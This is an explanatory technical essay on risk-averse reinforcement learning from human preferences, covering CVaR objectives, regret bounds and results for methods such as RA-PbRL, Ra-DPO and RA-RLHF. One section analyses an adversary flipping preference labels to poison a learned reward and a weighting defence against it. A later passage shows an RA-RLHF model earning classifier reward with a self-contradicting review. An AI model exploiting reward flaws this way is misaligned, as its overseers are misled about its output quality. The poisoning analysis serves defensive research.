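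Planning also takes more computation than in the two-step example. The features may describe a trajectory as a whole, so its reward may not split into steps. The agent then can't subtract rewards from b along the way, so the planner keeps the complete history and calculates the shortfall at the end. (This calculation needs a minimum over actions, although the paper's appendix prints a maximum.) With four states, three actions and six steps, there are 248,832 complete histories from one starting state, and more than 10¹⁶² deterministic policies that behave differently. Zhao and colleagues call the algorithm computationally efficient, but they assume a planner for known problems and don't explain how to search all pairs of remaining policies. They list computational complexity as something to improve.

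### The regret bound for static CVaR

Regret here is the total shortfall in CVaR of both policies in every episode, compared with the best policy. Ignoring logarithms and constants, Zhao and colleagues prove that with high probability

regret ≤ (1/α) · (S²A·H^(3/2) + d) · √K

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and K the number of episodes. The part with S, A and H is the cost of learning the transitions, and the part with d is the cost of learning the reward.

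The agent improves over time because the bound on total regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes double that bound, so the bound on average regret halves. The factor 1/α makes the bound larger for smaller tails. Moving from α = 0.4 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by 8, and the agent needs 64 times as many episodes to get the same guarantee on average regret.

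The factor for the transitions comes from CVaR's sensitivity to small changes in probability. If a policy returns 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, its CVaR is 1 − p/α as long as p is at most α. At α = 0.05, an error of one percentage point in p changes CVaR by 0.2. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) states that, in general, CVaR changes by at most the range of returns times the largest gap between the two distribution functions, divided by α.

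The bound describes a trend but is far too loose to predict performance. With four states, three actions, six steps and one reward feature for each state and action (d = 12), the bracket is about 717. Average regret can't exceed 2 per episode because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the omitted constants and logarithms equal one, the guarantee improves on this trivial limit only after about 800,000 episodes at α = 0.4 and 51 million at α = 0.05.

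It also has no term for the slope of the link function. A flatter link makes the labels less informative, so the omitted constant has to depend on the slope.

The factor 1/α may be larger than necessary. Zhao and colleagues also give a lower bound on static regret, but α doesn't appear in it. Wang and colleagues prove that when the agent observes its rewards directly, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAK/α). They also prove that their algorithm matches this bound if returns have a continuous distribution.

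The square root of α appears because small probabilities are easier to estimate in absolute terms. At α = 0.05, policies that fail 5% and 4.5% of the time have CVaRs of 0 and 0.1, and about 1,900 runs give a standard error of half a percentage point for a failure rate. At α = 0.5, the same gap in CVaR corresponds to failure rates of 50% and 45%, and 100 runs give a standard error of 5 points. The agent needs roughly 1/α times as much data, which adds a factor of 1/√α to the regret.

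*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) removes the continuity assumption, which rarely holds in finite problems. Its bound has a leading term of order √(SAK/α), plus terms proportional to 1/α that grow more slowly with K. For the small problem above with α = 0.05 and the paper's constants, the leading term exceeds the others only after more than a trillion episodes.

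### RA-PbRL in experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested RA-PbRL on a problem with four states, three actions and six steps, at risk levels of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, with 50 trials for each setting. They compared it with PbOP, which maximizes the mean, and with the algorithm from *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023), which optimizes nested CVaR.

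RA-PbRL's regret grew linearly with the number of episodes at first, then more slowly. At lower α, its regret was higher and its results varied more between trials. The researchers report that its regret was significantly lower than that of the other algorithms in bad scenarios. The comparison on static CVaR favours RA-PbRL because neither of the other algorithms was designed to maximize it.

The second test was Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. The algorithms trained on 10 million time steps and 10,000 preference labels, which a program generated from each run's total reward. The states and actions are continuous, so the researchers replaced the exact search over policies with linear models trained by gradient descent, and undid updates that moved the models too far. The regret bound doesn't cover this version. RA-PbRL again did better than the baselines, here PbOP and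 TRC (a method for CVaR-constrained reinforcement learning).

Neither test used human raters. The theory requires the designer to know the link function and all the relevant features. The paper lists the linear reward and the restriction to pairs of trajectories as limitations.

### Comparing every run with one reference

RA-PbRL runs two new policies per episode, while the fixed-reference protocol of Ni and Lai needs only one. Ni and Lai introduced this protocol in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026), which assumes that nobody tampers with the labels and studies how many runs and comparisons the agent needs. Their later paper, from September 2026, allows tampering, uses one comparison per episode and bounds regret.

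Subtracting the reference's unknown return doesn't change the ranking of policies, because CVaR's shift property means every policy's CVaR changes by the same amount. If that return is 6 in the two-step example, the best policy's CVaR falls from 5 to −1 and the always-safe policy's falls from 4 to −2, so the difference is still 1. Ni and Lai assume that rewards add up over steps, so the agent can also subtract the reference's reward at each step and plan with the remaining threshold instead of the whole history.

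Zhao and colleagues criticize Chen and colleagues for comparing with a random reference, because the regret of those reference runs grows in proportion to K. With a fixed reference, the agent doesn't need to run the reference policy again, and Ni and Lai count only the regret of the new runs.

The choice of reference still affects how fast the agent learns, because comparing every trajectory with an excellent one makes the worst trajectories hard to tell apart. The bound is proportional to 1/κ, where κ is again the lowest slope of the link function over all possible reward differences. Suppose returns range from −5 to 0 and the link is logistic. A reference with return 0 can differ from a trajectory by 5, where the slope is 0.0066, so 1/κ is about 150. With a mediocre reference at −2.5, the largest difference is 2.5 and 1/κ is about 14.

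### Learning when someone flips labels

In the September 2026 paper, an adversary sees each label and may reverse it, up to C times in K episodes. The algorithm, WSP-CVaR-RLHF, is given an upper limit on C but not which labels were reversed. Repeating a comparison would help expose a reversed label, but the protocol allows only one comparison per episode.

A false label does the most damage when the agent has little other evidence about the features involved. The algorithm therefore calculates an uncertainty score u for each new trajectory and gives its label the weight

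weight = min(1, χ/u)

where χ is a limit set in advance. Suppose 100 earlier comparisons bear on one feature and none on another. With κ = 0.2 and the algorithm's regularization constant set to 1, u is 0.22 for a trajectory with only the first feature and 1 for one with only the second. At χ = 0.25, the first label gets full weight and the second gets a weight of 0.25. The algorithm sets the weight before it sees the label, and each flip can then widen the error allowance by at most χ.

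The algorithm fits the reward to the weighted labels and keeps a set of plausible reward functions around the fit, wide enough to allow for C flipped labels. It then looks for the combination of reward function, threshold and policy with the highest CVaR, and runs that policy. The agent does well if this optimistic estimate was right, and otherwise the new label helps to correct the reward.

When the agent knows the transition probabilities and total rewards have a fixed scale, the regret is at most of the order

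(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

Here d is again the number of reward features. At α = 0.05, the first term is 4.5 times as large as at α = 1, and the second is 20 times as large.

A simple case explains the difference. Suppose the worst fraction α of trajectories share a feature that no others have. About αK labels then bear on that feature, so random noise leaves an error proportional to 1/√(αK) in its estimated reward. CVaR depends only on these trajectories, so the regret per episode has the same order and adds up to √(K/α) over K episodes. An adversary can aim all C flips at the same αK labels, shifting their average by C/(αK), which adds up to C/α over K episodes.

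With 6,000 episodes and α = 0.05, about 300 labels concern the tail. Noise gives the average of these labels a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points, but 20 targeted flips shift that average by 6.7 points. If the 20 flips were spread randomly across all the labels, only one would hit the tail on average.

The general proof uses the tail weights from the reweighting formula, which average one and never exceed 1/α. For labels with full weight, the proof uses both the average and the maximum. The tail weights over K episodes add up to about K, and the product of this sum and 1/α appears under a square root. For labels that the algorithm has down-weighted, the proof uses only the maximum, and the uncertainty these labels leave grows in proportion to C. Ni and Lai prove no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm might reduce the harm from a flip.

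If the agent must also learn the transitions, the bound gains a term of order (H/α)·(SA + S√(AK)), even though the adversary can't falsify transitions. In this term, √K is multiplied by the full factor 1/α, as in RA-PbRL's bound. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that a sharper analysis could reduce the term, because their method accounts for how precisely an agent can estimate rare events.

### Four attacks on a small problem

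Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a two-step problem with nine policies ("controllers"), four final outcomes and two reward features, at α = 0.2. They simulated four attacks (greedy, random, truth-aware and misleading-target), each of which flipped 20 labels in 6,000 episodes. The baseline allows for the same number of flips but gives every label full weight. For each attack, total regret was averaged over ten trials, and the table shows the range of these averages across the four attacks.

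| | WSP-CVaR-RLHF | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known transitions | 2,600–2,700 | 5,370–5,500 |
| Unknown transitions | 3,560–3,630 | 5,940–6,030 |

With known transitions, weighting the labels cut regret by about half, and it helped in all ten trials under every attack. The kind of attack made little difference, which suggests that most of the regret came from the algorithm's allowance for possible label flips rather than the flips themselves.

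A third method, which ignored the possibility of tampering, sometimes had lower regret than both robust methods because it kept a smaller set of plausible rewards and explored less. But its error estimates failed under heavier truth-aware attacks. With known transitions, its set contained the true reward throughout in 80% of trials with 60 flips and in none with 80 flips. Both robust methods kept the true reward in their sets in every trial. The experiment supports weighting as a lower-regret way to keep error estimates valid, but it doesn't show that defending against a few flips always improves the policy.

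The planning problem was small enough for the researchers to solve exactly. For larger problems, the theorem assumes an exact planner that nobody has supplied.

### When CVaR magnifies a reward error

Flipped labels are one source of reward error, and the reweighting formula shows how errors from any source affect CVaR. Let R be a policy's true return, R̂ its estimated return and e = R̂ − R the error on each trajectory. Let w be the weights that give the CVaR of R. The same weights are permitted for R̂, though they may not be the ones that give its lowest average, so

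CVaR_α(R̂) ≤ E[w·R̂] = CVaR_α(R) + E[w·e]

Swapping R and R̂ gives a lower limit of CVaR_α(R) + E[ŵ·e], where ŵ are the weights for the estimated returns.

If every trajectory's error is at most ε, both limits are within ε of the true CVaR, because the weights average one. CVaR is then no more sensitive to the errors than the mean is. If only the worst trajectories have errors, their weights can reach 1/α, and CVaR can change by up to 1/α times as much as the mean.

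A policy that returns −10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise has a mean return of −0.5 and a CVaR at 0.05 of −10.

| Error in the estimated returns | Change in mean | Change in CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All returns 1 too high | +1 | +1 |
| Only the −10s 1 too high | +0.05 | +1 |
| Only the 0s 1 too high | +0.95 | 0 |
| 5% of runs, all with return 0, scored −20 | −1 | −10 |

The second row shows the full magnification of 20. In the last row, the errors are on good trajectories but are large enough to push those trajectories into the estimated tail. An agent would then avoid a policy for a fault the policy doesn't have.

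The same limits apply to choosing a policy. If a reward model is accurate to within ε on every trajectory, the policy with the highest estimated CVaR has a true CVaR within 2ε of the best, for any α. If the designer knows only that the average absolute error is at most ε under each policy, the guarantee weakens to 2ε/α. With α = 0.05 and an average error of 0.1, the chosen policy's CVaR could be as much as 4 below the best, whereas a policy chosen by estimated mean return would have a true mean at most 0.2 below the best. Average accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore gives little assurance about the tail, and a designer who plans to optimize CVaR should test the reward model separately on the worst trajectories.

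## Applying CVaR at every step

Nested CVaR applies the tail average at every step, to the value of everything that follows, instead of once to the whole return. For a fixed policy, the value of a state s is

V(s) = CVaR_α[r + V(s′)], with V = 0 after the last step

where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. If the state and action determine the reward, the shift property moves it outside the tail average. This gives r + CVaR_α[V(s′)], the form that Chen and colleagues use under the name iterated CVaR.

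Suppose a machine runs for two independent steps and loses 10 with probability 0.1 at each. The total is −20 with probability 0.01, −10 with probability 0.18 and 0 otherwise, so the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is

(0.01·(−20) + 0.09·(−10)) / 0.1 = −11

The nested calculation works backwards from the second step. The worst tenth of outcomes at that step is a loss of 10, so its CVaR is −10. Adding this to the first step's outcome gives −20 after a loss and −10 otherwise. The worst tenth of these is −20, so the nested CVaR is −20, although α is 0.1 and the probability of losing at both steps is 0.01.

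In the reweighting formula, the hypothetical opponent can now multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step, so the weight on a trajectory can reach 1/αⁿ over n random steps. With ten steps instead of two, the static CVaR is about −28.5, but the nested CVaR is −100, an outcome that occurs once in 10 billion runs. Even α = 0.95, which looks mild, allows a weight of 169 over 100 steps.

### What the recursion gains and loses

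The main advantage is that ordinary dynamic programming works again. A planner can find the best action in each state by working backwards, without tracking a remaining threshold as static planning does. The agent also has no reason to abandon its plan halfway, because the value it calculates mid-run is the one the original plan used.

Applying CVaR at every step can lower the static CVaR, as in the earlier two-step problem, where the agent receives 0 or 6 and then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble. At α = 0.5, the nested planner always takes the sure 4, which gives a static CVaR of 4. The policy with the best static CVaR, 5, gambles after receiving 0, and its nested CVaR is 0.

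Nested CVaR is also harder to interpret, because it depends on more than the return distribution. If the machine's whole loss became known in a single step, with the same probabilities of −20, −10 and 0, the nested CVaR would be −11 instead of −20. Zhao and colleagues make the same point with two policies that have identical return distributions. Raters who see only finished trajectories would have no reason to prefer either policy, so the choice between them would depend only on the designer's criterion.

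Zhao and colleagues describe nested measures as more conservative than static ones, which is often but not always true. Suppose an agent goes to state A or state B with equal probability. A returns −40 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and B always returns −20. At α = 0.5, both states have a CVaR of −20, so the nested CVaR is −20. The worst half of all runs contains every −40 and three quarters of the −20s, so the static CVaR is −25. The nested CVaR is less conservative here because it averages the −40s with some of A's zeros before comparing A with B.

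### Why labels on whole trajectories are enough

The recursion uses the reward of each step, which labels on whole trajectories don't determine. Zhao and colleagues get around this by starting from the total reward and letting the policy depend on the full history:

W(complete trajectory) = its total reward

W(history) = CVaR_α[W(history plus the next action and state)]

The tail average is over the next state, with the action given by the policy. They prove that, when the total is a sum of step rewards, this recursion and the ordinary one give the same value at the start. The reason is that at every point

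W(history) = reward collected so far + V(current state)

This holds at the end, where no reward is left to collect. If it holds at the next step, then W at the current step is the CVaR of the reward so far plus what follows. Given the history, the reward so far is a constant, so we can move it outside the CVaR by the shift property, which leaves the ordinary recursion. At the start the agent has collected no reward, so W and V are equal.

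For the machine, W after the first step is −20 if there was a loss and −10 if there wasn't, and the CVaR of these values at 0.1 is again −20. The calculation uses only total rewards, so two reward functions that divide the same totals differently between steps give every policy the same nested CVaR. Adding a constant to every total shifts every policy's nested CVaR equally, so it also doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero point.

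The history-based version also covers scores for a whole run that aren't sums of step rewards, such as a rater's overall impression of a drive. Dynamic programming still works, but over histories instead of states, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

### Iterated CVaR with human feedback

ICVaR-HF, by Chen and colleagues, was the first algorithm with a regret guarantee for risk-sensitive learning from comparisons. It assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and, as in Ni and Lai's work, a known link function with a slope of at least κ > 0.

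The algorithm first runs an arbitrary policy once and stores the resulting trajectory as a benchmark. Each episode then has four steps:

1. Among the reward functions and transition models that are still plausible, find the combination that promises the highest nested CVaR.
2. Plan backwards under that combination and run the resulting policy once.
3. Ask the rater to compare the new trajectory with the benchmark.
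4. Update both sets of plausible models.

The reward update keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood on all labels so far is within a fixed margin of the best. The algorithm subtracts the benchmark's reward at each step, so it works with returns relative to the benchmark and never determines the individual step rewards. By Zhao and colleagues' own equivalence result, every split into step rewards with the right totals has the same nested CVaR, so their objection that the split is probably not unique doesn't matter.

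The update for the transitions uses the threshold formula for CVaR. At each state and action the agent visits, the algorithm finds the threshold at which the expected shortfall differs most across the plausible models. It then compares the models' predictions with the shortfall at the next state the agent actually reached. This tests the models on the quantity that the nested CVaR depends on.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret over K episodes of H steps is at most

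√(K·H³/α^(H+1)) · (√(H·D_P) + √(D_R/κ))

where D_P and D_R measure how rich the sets of possible transition models and reward functions are. The exponent of α grows with the length of an episode. At α = 0.05 and H = 6, this factor alone multiplies the bound by about 36,000, compared with 20 for the factor 1/α in RA-PbRL's static bound.

Much of that is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with known rewards and linear transition models in which every algorithm has regret of at least order √(K/α^(H−1)). At α = 0.05, an outcome that requires landing in the worst fraction α at five transitions in a row has probability 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The nested criterion can depend entirely on that outcome, and the agent needs about 3.2 million episodes, on average, to see it once.

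### The objection to a fixed benchmark

Zhao and colleagues object that reference runs make linear regret unavoidable. This depends on their definition of regret, which counts the shortfall of both policies behind each comparison. If the policy that produced the reference runs has a nested CVaR 0.3 below the best policy's, it adds 0.3 to the regret in each episode, or 300 over 1,000 episodes, however good the agent's other policy becomes. RA-PbRL avoids this because both of its policies improve.

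The objection is correct under that definition, but it counts runs against ICVaR-HF that never happen. Counting both policies makes sense if each comparison requires two new runs, such as two drives with passengers on board. It makes much less sense for a stored trajectory, because reusing it exposes no one to new risk.

### RA-PbRL's bounds for the nested criterion

RA-PbRL handles nested CVaR with the same procedure as static CVaR and changes only how it evaluates policies. Zhao and colleagues report that regret followed the same pattern under both criteria in their small test problem. The guarantees differ considerably, however. With S states and A actions, and again ignoring logarithms and constants, learning the transitions contributes

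(1/α) · H^(3/2) · S·A · √(K/p)

to the nested regret bound, where p is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a given state at a given step. Learning the reward contributes a term proportional to d/(κ√q), where d is the number of reward features and q is the smallest probability that a feature is active (nonzero) in a trajectory. The printed theorem has no √K in this second term. That is probably an omission, because both expressions in the paper's lower bound contain it.

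The probabilities p and q matter because the nested criterion can give full weight to very rare events. Suppose a state occurs in one run out of 1,000, so p = 1/1,000. After K runs the agent has seen it about K/1,000 times, so the error in its estimate of what follows is of order √(1,000/K). If the policy's value depends entirely on that state, the regret per episode has the same order, and the total regret grows like √(1,000·K), which equals √(K/p).

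Static CVaR limits this effect. Suppose three unlikely events in a row, each with probability 0.1, lead to a crash, and the estimated reward of the crash is too high by 1. This error changes the mean by 0.001 and the static CVaR at level 0.1 by at most 0.01, but it can change the nested CVaR by the full 1. The same applies to a reward feature that is active only in crashes, since the agent gets few labels about it and the nested CVaR may depend on nothing else. A reward model's accuracy on typical trajectories is therefore even less reassuring for nested CVaR than for static CVaR.

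This bound has no explicit exponential factor in H, but 1/√p can grow exponentially with H. If reaching the rarest state requires H − 1 successive events, each with probability α, then p = α^(H−1), and (1/α)/√p equals the factor in Chen and colleagues' bound. The RA-PbRL bound is better when every reachable state is fairly common, but worse when some state is rarer than α^(H−1).

Suppose p = 0.001 and α = 0.05 in the earlier problem with four states, three actions and six steps. With the omitted factors set to one, the transition term alone falls below the trivial limit of 2 per episode only after about 3 billion episodes. The whole static bound does so after 51 million.

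The lower bound is the smaller of two expressions, proportional to √(A·K/p) and √(A·K/q). Zhao and colleagues build a hard problem for each and conclude that in some cases neither factor can be avoided. The risk level doesn't appear in the lower bound, so it leaves open whether the extra 1/α in the upper bound is necessary.

### A nested measure over tokens

In language models, a natural step is one token, a word or piece of a word that the model adds to its response. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Ra-DPO, a method that builds a nested risk measure over tokens into direct preference optimization.

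Ordinary DPO uses the fact that, with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in same-prompt comparisons. The policy can therefore stand in for the reward model. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(u), where u = β·log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β·log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

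Ra-DPO repeats the argument for every token, with a risk-sensitive value in place of r. The constants cancel again because of the shift property, but an extra term δ survives:

loss = −log σ(u − δ), where δ = β·D(y_l) − β·D(y_w)

D(y) = Σ over tokens of Φ[log(π_ref(z)/π(z))], with z drawn from π_ref

Here z is a possible next token, given the prompt and the response so far, and Φ is the risk measure, either CVaR or the entropic value. If Φ is the mean, D is the sum of KL divergences over the tokens, and the method reduces to the earlier method TDPO. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the other by 5, so u = 1. If D is 2 for the preferred response and 4 for the other, δ is 0.2, which raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.37.

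Lowering D along the dispreferred response reduces the loss, but so does raising D along the preferred one. A second version, Ra-DPO₂, blocks the gradient through the preferred response and multiplies δ by an adjustable weight, which Zhang and colleagues add to make training more stable.

This loss is a reasonable way to penalize uneven drift, but it isn't the exact solution of a nested CVaR problem. The paper's recursion takes an ordinary average over tokens and applies the risk measure to the value of the next state. In text generation, the chosen token fixes the next state, so the measure has nothing random to act on. The derivation later applies the measure to the choice of token, where the recursion had an average.

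### What the risk parameter does

Zhang and colleagues call the risk parameter μ and set it to 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99 for CVaR, but they don't state outright which tail it selects. Their appendix defines CVaR for losses, with a confidence level, so μ = 0.99 would average the largest 1% of the log ratios. If μ were instead the fraction of outcomes to include, it would average the largest 99%, which is nearly the mean. (The derivation flips the sign inside Φ, so a low tail of values has to become a high tail of log ratios.)

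The difference can be very large. The table gives the contribution to D when training changes the probability of a token that starts a harmful reply and all the other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

| Probability of the harmful token | Mean (KL) | Largest 1% | Largest 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.014 | 2.30 | 0.014 |
| Rises from 0.01% to 1% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

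### Results for Ra-DPO

Zhang and colleagues measured reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response, and drift, the sum of KL divergences over tokens. On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, the first version of Ra-DPO matched or beat TDPO's accuracy with less drift. They report that Ra-DPO₂ almost always had higher accuracy and less drift, with either risk measure, on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. When they repeated one setting with three random seeds, they described Ra-DPO's accuracy as comparable to the baseline's but more stable, with consistently low drift.

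They also compared the dialogue models with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark, whose length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' bias toward long answers.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1 ± 1.9% | 44.7 ± 0.4% |
| PPO, offline variant | 52.1 ± 1.8% | 51.9 ± 0.5% |
| KTO, based on prospect theory | 51.5 ± 1.8% | 50.2 ± 0.6% |
| TDPO₁ | 51.9 ± 1.8% | 53.0 ± 0.6% |
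| TDPO₂ | 52.2 ± 1.6% | 52.2 ± 0.5% |
| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.5 ± 1.8% | 53.9 ± 0.5% |
| Ra-DPO₂ | 52.1 ± 1.8% | 55.7 ± 0.5% |

The plain win rates are too close to separate the methods. Ra-DPO₂'s length-controlled lead of 2.7 points over the best TDPO version is larger than the stated errors can explain. But the judge was a 12-billion-parameter open model that rated all of these small models about level with GPT-4. Since it failed to detect that difference, its ratings are poor evidence for a gap of a few points.

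### Drift and rare bad responses

In Ra-DPO, risk means moving away from the reference model. D depends only on the two models' token probabilities, so a harmless change of style counts as much as a dangerous change if both affect the probabilities equally. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity. They aim to stop alignment training from damaging the model's reasoning and decision-making.

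In every column of the table of harmful tokens, making one harmful token ten times rarer is penalized at least as heavily as making another a hundred times more common. When the measure averages the largest 1%, the first penalty is about 230 times the second. This happens because D draws tokens from the reference model, which almost never produces the second token. The preference term u can still make that token less likely, but only if the labelled pairs include responses containing it, and the drift penalty works against this.

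Staying close to the reference helps when the reference is already safe and the main danger is that training will damage the model. A model that loses its ability to check a drug dose could cause rare, serious harm, and a limit on drift might prevent that. If the reference produces the rare bad responses, the same limit helps preserve them. Avoiding those responses requires a tail criterion on a reward or cost that measures how bad a response is, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding risk-awareness to methods that model costs as well as rewards.

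## Training language models on their worst outputs

A language model has far too many possible responses for exact planning, so engineers train it by policy gradient. They sample responses, score them, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the mean return, the gradient is

∇E[R] = E[(R − c)·∇log π(τ)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters, π(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the policy, and c is any constant. The choice of c doesn't affect the gradient, because probabilities always sum to one and ∇log π(τ) therefore averages zero.

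### The CVaR policy gradient

The threshold formula extends this to CVaR. For a fixed threshold b, it contains only an ordinary expectation. At the best threshold, the α-quantile q, a tiny change in b has no effect on the objective, so the derivative involves only the policy:

∇CVaR_α(R) = −(1/α)·E[(q − R)⁺·∇log π(τ)]

Trajectories below the quantile have negative weight, and the rest have zero weight. The update therefore makes the trajectories below the quantile less likely, especially the worst ones. In the earlier example with ten equally likely returns from −20 to 11, the quantile at α = 0.25 is 4. The return −20 gets a weight of −24, the return 0 gets −4, and the other eight get zero.

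*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) analyzes two problems with this gradient. One is that it wastes most of the data. The paper uses 400 episodes per update, but only 20 of them fall in the tail at α = 0.05, so the agent needs about 1/α times as many episodes as it would to optimize the mean.

The other problem, called blindness to success, is that the agent can't learn from good runs outside the tail. Suppose an automatic checker scores answers 0 or 1, and a model fails 30% of the time. At α = 0.1, the quantile and every score in the tail are 0, so every answer gets zero weight in the update and the model learns nothing. Cutting the failure rate to 29% would leave CVaR at 0.

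Greenberg and colleagues show this in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes away 32 points on average. A longer path avoids the guard and has the higher CVaR at 0.05. During ordinary CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes all returned −32, and the gradient was zero.

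A bigger batch doesn't help. If a share β > α of the returns are tied for worst, the probability of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²). For β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, this probability is less than one in 10 million even after a million updates.

The remedy is to start at α = 1, where every trajectory counts, and lower the risk level gradually. At update m out of M, Greenberg and colleagues use

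α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α)·m/(ρM))

In the maze, with M = 250 and ρ = 0.8, the level fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates and stayed there for the last 50.

This schedule was not enough on its own. The agent now learned from the long path, but it was not cautious enough early in training to prefer that path, so it settled on the short one. It learned to take the long path only when the researchers also oversampled episodes with expensive guards and gave those episodes less weight to correct for the oversampling. This requires some control over the training conditions. For a language model, the obvious equivalent is to oversample hazardous prompts.

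### Why algorithms estimate the quantile too

The gradient requires the quantile q, so an algorithm has to estimate it. Training a network to predict CVaR directly doesn't avoid this step. A network learns a statistic by minimizing a loss, such as squared error for the mean or an asymmetric absolute error for a quantile, and no loss function has CVaR alone as its minimizer.

Suppose there were a loss whose expected value is minimized only by predicting a policy's CVaR. Let α = 0.5, and consider one policy that always returns 0 and another that returns −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 0, so predicting 0 would minimize the expected loss under each. Predicting 0 would then also minimize the expected loss under a coin flip between the policies, since that is the average of the two expected losses. But the mixture's CVaR is −2.5, so no such loss exists.

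Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that a suitable loss does exist for VaR and CVaR together, under mild conditions. The threshold formula leads to a simple example. With b as the predicted quantile and v as the predicted CVaR, the loss

−e^v·(1 + b − (b − R)⁺/α − v)

has the lowest expected value when both predictions are right. The best b maximizes b − E[(b − R)⁺]/α, whatever v is. That maximum equals the CVaR, and setting the derivative with respect to v to zero then gives v equal to it. Fissler and Ziegel extend the result to spectral risk measures that combine finitely many CVaRs, provided the algorithm also predicts the corresponding quantiles.

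Algorithms either take the quantile from a batch of samples or train a second network to predict it. The two main methods for training language models on CVaR differ in which approach they use.

### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues take the tail from the batch. Their method, RA-RLHF, starts from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and repeats four steps:

1. Draw B prompts and generate one completion for each.
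2. Score the completions with a fixed reward model.
3. Keep the B₀ completions with the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy using only those completions.

Each prompt has only one completion, so the method targets CVaR pooled across prompts, which unknown per-prompt constants in a learned reward can distort.

The schedule follows Greenberg and colleagues, without the oversampling. Training starts with whole batches, then the number of samples used in each update, B₀, falls steadily to αB. In a comparison of settings, α was between 0.2 and 0.4, and B₀ reached its final value only after 95% of training. With α = 0.4, the average update used nearly 70% of the batch, so this was a mild form of risk aversion.

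A controller adjusts the strength β of the KL penalty. If the divergence from the reference model is 10% above its target, β rises by 1%, and no single adjustment exceeds 2%. The controller measures the divergence only on the selected completions.

The policy update only approximates the CVaR gradient because it uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each return with a prediction from a second network, the critic, and makes better-than-predicted responses more likely. In the example with ten returns, α = 0.25 would select −20, 0 and 4. If the critic predicts their average of −5.33, PPO reinforces the responses that return 0 and 4, although seven of the ten returns are higher than both. The CVaR gradient never reinforces a response in the tail. The discrepancy shrinks if the prompt largely determines which completions fall in the tail. RA-RLHF then amounts to ordinary RLHF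 with extra training on hard prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to continue movie reviews positively, or web comments and other text without toxicity. Existing classifiers supplied the rewards, so the researchers didn't fit a reward model to preference labels. The table gives the average score (higher is better) on the hardest test prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs.

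| Task and model | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

RA-RLHF did best on every task. The toxicity gains are much larger than the variation between runs, and the GPT-2 gain on movie reviews is about two standard errors. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

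The researchers chose the hard prompts by the score of the prompt itself (at most −2.5 for movie reviews) and averaged the scores of the completions. The resulting averages are not CVaRs, and a model could do well on them and still occasionally produce a terrible response.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from risk aversion. Chaudhary and colleagues report that RA-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF over the full set of prompts as well as the hardest ones, and that lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76. If ordinary RLHF had found the best policy for its own objective, no risk-averse method could have a higher mean under the same KL penalty. Extra training on hard prompts may simply have made optimization more effective. RA-RLHF models were also slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews (perplexity 47.4, compared with 44.3),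 so they may have gained reward by moving further from ordinary text.

In one sample, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continues by calling the acting fantastic. The classifier gives this a good sentiment score, even though the review now contradicts itself.

### One model for many risk levels

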